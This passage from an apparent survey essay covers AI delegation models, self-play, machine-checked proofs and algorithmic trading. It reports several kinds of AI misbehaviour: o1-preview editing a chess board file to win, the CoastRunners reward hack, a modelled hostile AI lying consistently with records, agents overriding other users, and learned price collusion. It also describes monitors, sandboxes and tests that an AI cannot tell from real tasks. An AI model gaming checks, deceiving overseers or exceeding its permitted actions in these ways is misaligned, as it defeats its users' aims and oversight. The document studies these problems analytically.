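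They also conclude that full automation is unavoidable if AI keeps improving and people do not get better at using it. This is too strong even on their own assumptions, because the AI in their model draws on a limited pool of evidence. If the overlap is 10% and the whole pool would give the AI a precision of only 4, it will never reach the threshold of 5.7. This might be the case where a doctor examines patients in person, until sensors can record what she notices.

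Amin and colleagues leave measuring overlap in real workplaces to future research, so a hospital cannot yet look up its threshold. They also model only one kind of mistake, and people who give an AI's advice too little weight would need a different correction.

### The cost of checking

All of these models treat an answer as finished once somebody has chosen it. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, think the main difficulty comes afterwards, when someone has to check whether the machine did the right thing. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine with broadly human abilities.) They expect AI to take over much of what economists call judgement, while people's time for checking stays scarce.

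They compare two costs for every task. The cost to automate falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify is

*wt*/*S*,

where *w* is an expert's wage, *t* is how long a mistake takes to show up, and *S* is the expert's experience. A faulty line of code may fail within milliseconds, but a bad venture capital investment can take years to reveal itself. A firm automates a task when a machine costs less than a worker, and can afford to check the result when verification costs less than some budget. This gives four zones, here with rough examples:

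| | Affordable to check | Too costly to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone: a short piece of code with a clear test | Runaway risk zone: a long-range business plan |
| **Costly to automate** | Human artisan zone: fitting a kitchen | Pure tacit zone: mentoring a future manager |

They think this explains why people first adopted AI for chat, images and short pieces of code, which a user can judge in seconds. They worry most about the runaway risk zone, because a firm can profit from unchecked work while other people bear much of the harm.

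A task can move into that zone even if the AI's ability to do it stays the same. Suppose an expert earns 100 an hour, a mistake takes two hours to appear, and her experience is 5 on the model's scale. A check then costs 40, within a budget of 80. Staff gain experience through routine work or practice, and lose some of it over time. If they spend 40% of their time on routine work and 10% on practice, and lose a tenth of their experience each period, it settles at (0.4 + 0.1)/0.1, or 5. If AI then takes over three-quarters of the routine work, experience settles at 2 and the same check costs 100, which is over the budget. To keep experience at 5, staff would have to spend 40% of their time practising.

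Catalini and colleagues use the term "missing junior loop" for the idea that firms will train fewer beginners. They cite research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. That finding fits the idea, but it does not show that anyone has become worse at checking. Experts may also speed up their own replacement, because their corrections become training data. If firms use AI to do the checking instead, it may have the same blind spots as the AI it checks.

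The paper's headline measure of risk, the measurability gap, is the share of tasks that machines can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. This measure can understate the risk. Suppose machines can cheaply do 60 tasks out of 100 and people can afford to check 60, but only 40 are in both groups. The gap is zero, yet machines would do 20 tasks that people can't afford to check. The paper acknowledges that the unchecked tasks are what matter, but it still uses the gap to model how fast AI systems drift from their users' aims.

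### Will judgement or checking stay scarce?

Agrawal and colleagues argue instead that better tools make human judgement more valuable and may make full automation less likely. Catalini and colleagues reply that AI agents can already find opportunities by searching huge numbers of combinations, and will soon be able to work out the best action by simulating the consequences of each option. A manager who can recognise good work may still be unable to inspect the output of a hundred agents running at once.

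The last point is convincing, but part of their argument is true by definition. Once a machine can run a check, such as a software test, they count it as ordinary production rather than verification. Whatever they still call verification is therefore work that machines cannot yet do. Their model does not show how quickly that remaining work shrinks, which is the more useful empirical question.

The two skills also overlap, because deciding whether an AI agent did well takes payoff judgement. A computer could easily confirm that the agent had bought the cheapest flight, but not that the traveller would accept a long layover.

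Researchers could test the theories against each other by following work that is easy to check but whose aims are hard to settle, and seeing how it changes as AI improves. If people keep making the choices there, and firms pay more for those who choose well, Agrawal and colleagues are probably right. If people disappear from that work and remain mainly where mistakes take years to appear, the evidence favours Catalini and colleagues. Computer-checked mathematics is a promising example, because a program can easily check each step of a proof, but someone still has to decide which theorems are worth proving.

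According to MIT Sloan, Catalini thinks calls to restrict AI to assisting people will fail because of competition, and he wants firms to invest in monitoring and bring people back in when needed.

### An AI whose goals are uncertain

Athey and colleagues assumed that the firm knows how its AI chooses projects, even when the AI is biased. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) drops that assumption. In its model, the AI either shares its user's aims completely or tries to do as much harm as possible, and the user cannot tell which.

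Suppose a treatment would help 40% of a hospital's patients. Each success is worth 1, each failure is worth -1, and giving no treatment is worth zero. The hospital lets the AI use a feature that 40% of patients have. At best, these are exactly the patients who would benefit, the AI reports this, and the hospital treats only them, gaining 0.4 per patient. At worst, the feature identifies the same patients, but the AI lies and reports that the treatment would help none of them and two-thirds of everyone else. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report is consistent with the hospital's records. The hospital then treats the other 60%, none of whom benefit, and loses 0.6 per patient.

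One safeguard is to limit how many patients the AI can affect. If the treatment would help only 25% of patients, and the AI can use only a feature that separates 1% of patients from the rest, it can cause at most 1% to be mistreated. It could not persuade the hospital to treat the other 99%, because the treatment would have to help at least half of them, and the hospital knows it can't. The safeguard is weaker when the treatment would help about half of all patients, because the AI could then make a believable case for treating either group.

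In a later version, *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026), the hospital fixes how many patients in each group get the treatment, and the AI chooses which ones. This quota limits the damage, but each unit of possible gain still brings a unit of possible loss. Restricting the information available to the AI improves this trade-off.

For example, a hospital has 900 patients, of whom 400 would benefit from treatment. With unrestricted information and a quota of 400, the AI could produce anything from a gain of 400 to a loss of 400. A cautious hospital that puts a weight of 5/8 on the worst case and 3/8 on the best scores this at −100 and would rather treat nobody. Suppose the hospital instead cuts the quota to 150 and gives the AI only information that cannot single out patients with less than a one-in-three chance of benefiting. At best, all 150 benefit, and at worst, 50 benefit and 100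 do not, a net loss of 50. The weighted score is now 25, so using the AI is worthwhile.

When most patients would not benefit, the hospital lets the AI use information that identifies clear successes but limits information that could identify clear failures, because a hostile AI would use it to choose victims. When most patients would benefit, the hospital does the reverse.

Fudenberg and Liang also work out which groups of patients to hand over to the AI first. In their example, the treatment would help 44% of younger adults, 70% of the middle-aged and 10% of the oldest patients. As the hospital becomes more cautious, it stops relying on the AI for the oldest group, then for the middle-aged and finally for younger adults. An organisation that starts cautiously should therefore begin with younger adults, for whom the treatment's success rate is closest to 50%.

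A hospital already does fairly well by treating none of the oldest patients, so a good AI can add little there and a bad one can do a lot of damage. Many managers would nonetheless start with such clear cases. The 50% mark applies only because a failure does as much harm as a success does good. If failures did more harm, the cut-off would move, just as the bank's did when its payoffs changed.

The model therefore supports granting narrow authority at first, with a cap on the number of cases, restricted information and a preference for borderline groups. These limits may be hard to apply, because the hospital would have to be sure that nothing in the scans or doctors' notes could identify the patients least likely to benefit. Fudenberg and Liang leave open how to establish that for real data.

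They also leave open how to expand the AI's authority later, because their model covers a single round of decisions. A good record would be reassuring only if the AI could not behave well during a trial and badly afterwards. They cite Chen and colleagues, who propose tests that the AI cannot distinguish from real tasks. With enough of these tests, a misaligned system has to behave well to avoid detection.

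A completely hostile AI is an extreme assumption, and partial disagreement is probably more common. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) finds that handing over every kind of decision requires nearly perfect agreement on values, but handing over particular kinds can be reasonable with only moderate agreement if the AI is sufficiently more accurate than people or can do things they cannot. This result also favours granting authority one type of decision at a time.

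### Where the models would keep people

These models can imply conflicting uses of AI for the same job, such as choosing hospital patients for an operation. Under Athey and colleagues' model, doctors would have the final say if they broadly shared the hospital's aims and that authority would make them work noticeably harder. Under Amin and colleagues' model, the hospital would keep doctors who examine patients in person, because they have evidence the AI lacks, and might remove those who only read the same file as the AI. Under Catalini and colleagues' model, doctors would work where a mistake could go unnoticed for years. Under Fudenberg and Liang's model, the AI would choose among borderline patients, and a doctor would set one rule for everyone in the clear groups without considering each patient.

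The sharpest conflict is over borderline patients. Many hospitals would want a doctor to decide these cases, and Amin and colleagues' model supports this if an examination would reveal something new. Fudenberg and Liang's model has no such doctor. Its only alternative to the AI is to act on the group's known success rate, which is of little use to the hospital when it is close to 50%. Their advice is therefore better suited to work where people have no useful information about individual cases.

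Athey and colleagues' reasoning implies that someone who checks an AI that is right 99% of the time has very little reason to look carefully. A firm that follows Catalini and colleagues' advice would also have to give its checkers a reason to stay alert, for instance by planting known errors among the real cases. Otherwise it could pay for a lot of checking and still miss the rare serious mistake.

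Korinek (2026), in *AI and the Economics of Decision-Making*, argues that economists have thought a lot about AI that calculates or advises, but have barely begun to study AI that makes decisions to reach a goal people have set, or that sets its own goals. Most of the models in this section have this limitation, since they cover one choice with fixed payoffs. A firm that gives an AI agent a month-long project has to decide repeatedly whether to step in, and can learn from what the agent has done so far. These models offer little guidance on when the firm should step in.

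## Games and machine-checked mathematics

The people who built the first game-playing programs let them choose every move and changed them only after seeing the result of the game. They could wait because a lost game harmed nobody. By the 1990s, programs played backgammon and chess about as well as the best people, and nobody approved their moves.

Another advantage of games is that a program can generate its own experience. In self-play, it plays against copies of itself and changes its strategy according to the results.

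### Self-play, step by step

Rock-paper-scissors is enough to illustrate a simplified version of the method that Brown and Sandholm (2019) used in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*. A win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0.

Two copies of the program, A and B, start by choosing at random. In the first game, A plays rock and B plays paper, so A scores −1. A then works out what its other moves would have scored. Paper would have tied, which is 1 better, and scissors would have won, which is 2 better. These differences are A's regrets. A now chooses each move in proportion to that move's regret, so it plays paper a third of the time, scissors two-thirds of the time and rock never.

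Then it is B's turn to adjust. Against A's new strategy, rock and scissors each gain a third of a point on average, while paper loses two-thirds. B drops paper and splits its choices evenly between rock and scissors. This makes rock attractive to A again, and the program adds the new regrets to the old ones:

| A's strategy | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret from the first game | 0 | 1 | 2 |
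| Chance of each move | 0% | 33% | 67% |
| Regret added after B adjusts | 5/6 | 1/3 | −1/6 |
| Total regret | 5/6 | 4/3 | 11/6 |
| New chance of each move | 21% | 33% | 46% |

Without being given the answer, the program moves A's average strategy towards one-third for each move over many rounds. No opponent can beat that strategy in the long run.

Each step depends on a feature of closed settings. The copies can play because the rules fix the permitted moves, and the program can score the game because the rules also determine who has won. It can adjust because the result arrives at once and it has access to both strategies, so it can calculate what a different move would have earned. It can repeat this millions of times because losing uses only computing time, whereas an employer can't make a million bad hires to learn from them.

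### From chess to negotiation

In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, the Japanese game shogi and Go by playing against itself, starting from only the rules. For any position, a neural network estimated who would win and which moves were worth exploring. A search procedure used those estimates to choose moves, and the network was then adjusted to fit the results of the games. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, although it examined far fewer positions. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish 70 million.

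Chess programmers had spent decades writing down what makes a position good, but *Learning to Play* (2026) recounts that no scientist found rules of thumb that worked for Go, because the game was too subtle. Expert players knew things they could not put into words. AlphaZero did not need this knowledge, because the rules defined winning and the program learned which positions led to a win. People often give experts' unwritten knowledge as a reason to leave decisions to them, but it is therefore a much weaker reason when the goal itself is easy to write down.

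Unlike chess and Go players, who can see the whole board, poker players can't see each other's cards, so the usual method of looking a few moves ahead fails. Brown and Sandholm explain why with a version of rock-paper-scissors. If a program assumes that its opponent will always play each move a third of the time, every choice looks equally good, and it may as well play rock every time, but a real opponent would then switch to paper. Their poker program, Pluribus, allows for this by assuming that each player may continue in any of four ways. One is the strategy from self-play, and the other three lean towards folding, calling or raising. The rules allow thousands of bet sizes, but Pluribus considers at most 14 at a time.

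Pluribus's self-play took eight days on one server and would have cost about $144 in rented computing. Carnegie Mellon University reports that Pluribus then beat 13 professionals over 10,000 hands, facing five at a time. Each had won more than $1 million at poker. Pluribus won an average of 0.048 big blinds per hand, a very high rate according to Discover's *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold'em*. With a big blind of $100, that is $4.80 a hand.

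In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a program can aim for an equilibrium strategy, which will not lose on average whatever the opponent does. There is no such guarantee in six-player poker, and Brown and Sandholm doubt that an equilibrium strategy would even be wise there. Although the game has exact rules, they had to choose what counted as playing well, and they decided to aim for a program that consistently beat elite professionals.

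In 2022, Meta's Cicero played Diplomacy, a game in which seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once. Meta trained Cicero on messages from about 40,000 online games between people, because self-play alone could not be relied on to produce language or habits that people would recognise. A separate planning system chose its moves. Over 40 games in an online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10% of those who played more than once. Diplomacy's scoring does not count broken promises, so the rules could not determine how honest Cicero should be.

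General language models, which are not built for any particular game, were much weaker players in 2025. Google's Kaggle platform held a chess tournament for eight of them that August. OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 by four games to none in the final, while Kimi K2 lost its match because it kept failing to produce legal moves. Those models are now more than a year old, but a test that Palisade Research ran early in 2025 offers a more lasting lesson. Language models played Stockfish and could also type commands on the computer that held the game. OpenAI's o1-preview sometimes edited the file that recorded the board to give its own side a winning position. It could do this because nothing restricted its commands the way the rules of chess restricted its moves.

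### A high score for the wrong thing

A system can also defeat its designers' purpose without leaving the game. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite a boat race from the game CoastRunners, whose players generally try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress round it. In 2016 OpenAI trained a system to maximise those points, and it stayed in a lagoon, circling three targets that kept reappearing. It scored on average 20% higher than human players, even though its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way.

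The game had every feature of a closed setting, and its explicit goal and quick feedback helped the system learn the wrong behaviour thoroughly. The designers had assumed that the boat would collect points by racing, as human players do without being told. They noticed the mistake because anyone watching could see that the boat, on fire and going in circles, was not winning the race. From the scores alone, they would have had good reason to think that training had gone well. A system that ranks job applicants by how long similar people stayed with the firm could fail in the same way unnoticed for years, because nobody has as clear a picture of a good ranking.

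### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematics became a closed setting of this kind when people learned to write it in a form that computers can check. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one "exhaustively checked at the level of the foundations of math". Someone states a theorem in Lean, a programming language for such proofs, and a person or a machine proposes a proof. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. Nobody has to follow the reasoning or trust whoever produced it, and an AI agent whose proof fails can try again at once.

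People check proofs much more slowly. In June 1993, Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, several mathematicians had been checking the proof for two months when a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, and Wiles spent a year trying to repair it.

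In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of AI agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, following a published simplification of Wiles's argument. A researcher, Tianyi Peng, gave occasional instructions, such as asking the agents to finish a particular theorem soon. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. The agents succeeded only after Peng's team moved them to a platform that recorded which statements still needed proof.

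Anthropic then repeated the exercise without that platform and without anyone directing the agents. Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, report that 1,000 agents finished in 28.7 hours, with a proof one-seventh as long. But staff had given the agents a list of 60 statements to prove (the theorem and 59 milestones), the necessary definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the proof and 47 results already proved in the first exercise. Someone had thus divided the problem into parts beforehand, which is a large share of the work in a project this size.

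The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its original proof is longer still, at about 15,000 pages by roughly 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how company staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce 43.1 million lines of Lean. The work turned up 34 noteworthy departures from the published record that Axiom had to resolve, as well as many typing errors and missing conditions. These problems had remained in the literature for decades despite human review.

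Both of these projects started from existing proofs, but the third case produced new mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof, which is 17 million lines of Lean, with Claude. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. According to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), one independently written checker went through the whole proof in about 28 minutes. In Catalini and colleagues' terms, this work is cheap to verify, although compiling a proof can require powerful hardware. When the mathematician Kevin Buzzard tried to compile the first Fermat proof, he ran out of memory and had to borrow a 96-core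 machine from Anthropic.

### What people still did

In all these projects, people chose the theorem and were responsible for making sure that the machine had proved the one they had chosen.

| Proof | Who guided the approach | How people know the formal statement is right |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat, September | Peng, with occasional instructions, along a published route | A program matched it to the version in Lean's main library |
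| Fermat, November | Nobody during the run, but staff supplied 59 milestones and 47 proved results | Staff supplied the statement |
| Finite simple groups | Axiom's staff, using a detailed plan drawn from the literature | Mainly because the proof succeeded |
| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge at first, then increasingly Claude | Two programs matched it to the library's version, which experts had vetted |

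The last column matters because the kernel checks only that a proof fits its formal statement. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. Lean counts zero as a natural number, so setting *a*, *b* and *c* to zero and *n* to 3 gives a counterexample. This mistake would do little damage, because no proof of a false statement should pass. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy to prove is worse. If someone accidentally required *n* to be both greater than 2 and less than 2, the theorem would cover no numbers, and a proof would pass immediately.

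Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis were already in Mathlib, the library that Lean's users have built and reviewed, so a program could make the comparison. The classification depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, many of them new. As of mid-November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked its definitions of the 26 exceptional groups. He considers the existence of the proof by far the best evidence that the statement is right. That is reasonable for omissions, because if the definitions had left out a real group, the list would have been incomplete and no proof could have passed. A definition that let in too much would be harder to catch, since a longer list is easier to prove complete.

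Sometimes the checked theorem is not the paper's main result. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of its theorems came with Lean code. Buzzard found that in about 38 cases the code did not state the main result. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily be misled.

People also have to decide which checker to trust. Programmers found several bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers during 2026, and some worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of finding a proof, much as o1-preview had edited the chessboard. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that he had seen no agent try this unless someone asked it to. He still wrote a checker that has been proved never to accept a false proof, and the Lean community used it on the Riemann proof.

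It is less clear how much the Riemann proof owed to Alpöge's guidance. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his announcement, in which he says he was combining two ideas in a simplified setting and guided the work to the corresponding setting for the real problem. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* that extensive human guidance was critical and that current AI could not have done it alone. Alpöge's account supports the first claim. Settling the second would take an attempt without him, and the difference between the two Fermat runs, only about two months apart, is a reason not to rely on that claim for long.

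### What the checker leaves out

The kernel accepts a valid proof whether it is elegant or runs to 17 million lines that nobody has read. Mathematicians usually also want to know why a theorem is true. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that Buzzard remarked after the announcement that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". It also cites the mathematician Terence Tao, who wants his field to give less credit for being first to a proof and more for explaining it.

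Explanations are appearing, but more slowly than the checks did. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page draft guide, written with three AI systems, that still takes thirteen steps for granted. A much shorter formal proof, of 76,000 lines, appeared five days after the original.

So "produce a valid proof" was an incomplete statement of what mathematicians wanted, as "score points" was for the boat race, although a valid proof is still worth having. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) favour large-scale formalisation but are deeply concerned by calls to do it as fast as possible, which they think is more likely to do lasting damage than merely waste resources. When machines produce proofs this easily, someone has to decide which ones belong in the shared library and in what form, and the kernel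 cannot help with that decision.

### From closed problems to open ones

These results show that difficulty alone, a common explanation, cannot be why people keep decisions such as hiring and sentencing. The work in games and mathematics was extremely hard, and machines did much of it without anyone checking their reasoning. Similarly, under Agrawal and colleagues' model, people have no advantage merely because a case is complex.

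The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". That is plausible, and it would include a lot of software and engineering, but not decisions for which nobody has a definite test. An employer could invent a test for hiring, such as whether a new employee stays for two years, but would then depend on that measure as OpenAI depended on the boat's points. Self-play has a similar limit. Noam Brown suggested to Discover that the research behind Pluribus could help to combat fraud and guide self-driving cars. But a poker program can list every move the rules allow its opponents, while fraudsters look for moves that nobody has listed, and a car needs a simulator that resembles the street.

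Games and proofs also provide very little evidence about harmful mistakes. The first Fermat team could let its agents fail repeatedly because a failed proof hurts nobody. Anthropic still restricted the 1,000 agents in the second run. Martin and colleagues put each agent on its own virtual machine without internet access, had a classifier check every command before it ran, and used a separate monitor to review the agent team's actions. Nobody needed to supervise the mathematics, but a proof checker does not detect other harm, such as an agent deleting someone's files.

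Agents that serve different people are harder to organise than agents working to prove the same theorem. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of people who each had an agent and who shared something, such as a computing budget or a group food order. In all four environments, the group did worse than when a single agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about what other people wanted. Naming a leader and stating priorities clearly helped when agents shared a budget. With food orders, preventing agents from ordering until they had read their messages helped. Both remedies made the setting slightly more closed without changing the agents themselves.

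## Automated trading

Share trading has most of the features that make games easy for machines. The main difference is that mistakes cost real money, and some of it belongs to people who had no part in the decision.

### The path of one order

Suppose a pension fund wants to buy 100,000 shares in a company by the end of the day. One large order would push the price up, so the fund's manager uses a broker's algorithm to spread the purchases out and match the volume-weighted average price, which is the total spent on the company's shares that day divided by the number traded. If 400,000 shares trade at £10 and 600,000 at £10.10, that price is £10.06. If the fund paid an average of £10.05, it beat the benchmark by a penny a share, or £1,000 in total.

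Statistical models forecast how many shares will trade in each part of the day. If the forecast for the first hour is 20% of the day's volume, an algorithm buying 100,000 shares plans to buy 20,000 of them in that hour, a few hundred at a time. A smart order router picks the exchange or other venue for each small order. Before the order leaves the firm, separate software checks it against fixed limits. A price collar rejects an order too far from the current price, a size limit rejects one that is too large because someone typed an extra zero, and position and loss limits cap how much the firm can hold or lose. The exchange then matches the order with a seller, while other software monitors for unusual activity.

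| Step | What software decides | What people set |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Nothing, in this example | The share, the quantity, the deadline and the highest acceptable price |
| Forecast | Expected prices and volumes | The choice of data and model, and the tests a model must pass |
| Splitting | Size and timing of each small order | The benchmark, and how much of the market's volume to take |
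| Venue | Where each order goes | The list of permitted venues |
| Limit checks | Whether an order passes | The limits |
| Execution | Which buyer meets which seller | The exchange's matching rules |
| Monitoring | When to raise an alert | Who responds, and when to stop trading |

In automated trading, nobody approves the individual orders. *AI in Trading* (2026), from the Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body for wholesale markets, describes a currency dealer whose language models turn news and central bank reports into signals. Other models use the signals to predict prices, and a system that learns by trial and error adjusts the prices offered to clients. The dealer keeps the language models several steps away from the market because they are too slow to trade directly.

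Software is also taking on some of the work that comes before the instruction. The CFA Institute reports that in mid-2025 the investment firm Man Group confirmed it was using an AI agent, AlphaGPT, to come up with trading ideas, code them and test them on past data.

### Fast trading and AI trading

High-frequency trading means placing very large numbers of orders within tiny fractions of a second. It makes up just over half of trading volume in US shares and 24% to 43% in Europe, according to WatersTechnology's *Four years of academic study on HFT yields complicated results*. The European range comes from a sample of 100 stocks in May 2013, according to Mondo Visione's *ESMA Report Looks Into Extent Of HFT Activity In EU Equity Markets* (2014). The lower figure counts only firms whose main business is high-frequency trading, while the higher one also includes fast trading by other firms,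 such as investment banks. WatersTechnology's *HFT May Account for Three Quarters of European Equity Orders* gives a range of 58% to 76% for the same sample when measured by number of orders instead of value, because fast traders cancel many orders before anyone accepts them.

Neither figure measures AI, because a very fast program may follow a few fixed rules and an AI system may trade only once a month. A figure for "AI trading" would also depend on whether it included the pension fund's order if AI only forecast the day's volume. FMSB finds that small modules like this forecast are the most common use of AI. The Dutch markets regulator, AFM, says in *AI in Capital Markets* (2026) that machine learning is widespread in algorithmic trading but fully autonomous trading by AI agents is not.

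FMSB likewise concludes that AI in trading does not operate with full autonomy, a term it reserves for systems that nobody supervises. It also reports that many firms rely on automated processes for most of their trading decisions. Price collars, order-size limits and loss limits sit outside the AI, so even a model that behaves strangely can't send an order that breaks them.

FMSB drew these findings from discussions with its own members, who would bear the cost of new rules. It sees no clear need at present for separate rules for AI. Its review is good evidence of how firms set up their systems but weaker evidence that those setups are adequate. The AFM largely agrees about current practice but is more worried about the controls. It wants firms to show that safeguards still work after a model has retrained itself, and it asks whether regulators need further powers to deal with several firms'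 models together disrupting a market.

The EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2026), published a non-binding briefing in February for the national authorities that supervise algorithmic trading. It covers areas where those authorities had applied the rules differently, including limit checks, testing and outsourcing, and adds a section on AI. The differences matter because FMSB's reassurance depends on these controls, and firms in different EU countries may have faced different standards under the same law.

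### The Flash Crash

At 2.32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, with US share prices already falling, an investment company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, reconstructed what followed in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The company used an algorithm that aimed to sell an amount equal to 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. It completed the sale in about 20 minutes, although an earlier sale of this size had taken more than five hours.

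The 9% rule created a feedback loop between trading volume and the algorithm's selling. If 50,000 contracts had traded in the last minute, the algorithm would sell 4,500. If high-frequency traders then traded contracts among themselves and volume doubled, it would sell 9,000, even though no more long-term buyers had arrived. In one stretch of about 14 seconds, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

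At 2:45:28 p.m., the exchange's software stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price began to recover. Many individual shares fell further, because other firms' systems had paused automatically after the sharp price moves and few buyers remained. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60% away from their earlier level, some at a penny or less. The exchanges later cancelled those trades, but an investor who had sold at half price, which was within the 60% limit, had to accept the loss.

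The selling algorithm did what its users had asked. Its target was exact and easy to measure, like the boat's points in CoastRunners, but did not include the price. Other people also contributed to the crash. In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with spoofing (placing large orders he did not intend to complete), including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016.

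The SEC responded mainly with automatic limits on trading across the whole market. From June 2010, exchanges paused trading in a large company's shares if the price moved 10% in five minutes. In 2012, the SEC approved a system that blocks trades outside a price band that moves with the market. It also approved a ban on placeholder quotes, such as an offer to buy at a penny, which had produced many of the most absurd trades.

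### Knight Capital and the duty to set limits

In November 2010 the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, which it had proposed before the crash. The rule requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to block orders that would take it or a customer over a preset credit or capital limit, and to reject orders that look wrong in price or size or that duplicate others. The broker must generally control these checks itself rather than leave them to the customer. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the checks comply with the rule.

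The rule was in force when Knight Capital, one of the largest US share-trading firms, lost more than $460 million in a morning. According to the SEC's order against Knight (2013), the firm had written new code for its order router, but a technician failed to copy it to one of eight servers. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on an old function, abandoned in 2003 but never deleted. When the market opened on 1 August 2012, the server without the new code ran the old function, which no longer stopped when it had bought or sold enough.

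Knight's router had 212 small customer orders to fill. Over 45 minutes it sent millions of orders and completed more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Staff trying to fix the problem removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which made those servers run the old function too. By the time they stopped the router, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading and the price moved more than 10%.

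People had chances to intervene. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the emails were not designed as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block an order. Its main risk-monitoring tool relied on someone noticing a number on a screen.

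Investors rescued Knight with $400 million the following week, and a competitor merged with it in 2013. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in the agency's first case under Rule 15c3-5. In 2014 the SEC adopted Regulation SCI, which requires exchanges and other central market systems to test their technology and report failures. The regulation mostly does not cover ordinary brokers like Knight.

EU Regulation 2017/589, which took effect in 2018, specifies controls that a trading firm must build. The firm must test a new algorithm before it goes live, then release it with limits on such things as the number of shares and venues involved. It must also set price collars and cap order value, order volume and the number of messages. It must monitor its trading in real time and generate alerts within five seconds of a problem. In an emergency, it must be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at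 every venue at once, an ability known as kill functionality.

One requirement especially relevant to Knight's failure is that the system must switch itself off after a set number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. A person can let a blocked order through, but only for a specific trade, in exceptional circumstances and after the risk staff have checked it. In both cases the default is to stop, and a person has to take responsibility for continuing.

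These rules set the conditions for trading and leave each order to the software. A person couldn't have approved 4 million trades in 45 minutes, but a working limit would have stopped most of them. The rules also move the human work to an earlier stage, when someone chooses the limits and connects them to the software. The Knight case shows how little a limit achieves if nobody connects it.

### Learning to collude

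Fixed limits are designed to stop orders that are individually too large, too frequent or too far from the market price. They are much less useful against a series of normal-looking orders that together harm other traders. The AFM gives spoofing as an example. A system that learns by trial and error may learn to place buy orders because they raise the price at which it can sell, without any concept of misleading people.

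Learning systems may also keep prices favourable to themselves without communicating. Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020) tested this in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, using simulated firms that sold similar products. Each firm's program chose from a fixed list of prices and could remember only the previous round. It kept an estimate, *Q*, of the long-run value of each price, given what everyone had charged last time, and updated it after every round:

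new *Q* = (1 − *a*) × old *Q* + *a* × (profit + δ × best *Q* available next round).

Here *a* is how fast the program learns and δ is how much weight it gives future profit. Suppose *a* is 0.1, δ is 0.95, and the current estimate for a price is 100. If charging that price earns 8 and leads to a situation also worth 100, the new estimate is 100.3. The formula does not refer to the other firm or include an instruction to cooperate with it.

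Calvano and colleagues measured the result as a share of the possible gain from collusion:

(actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

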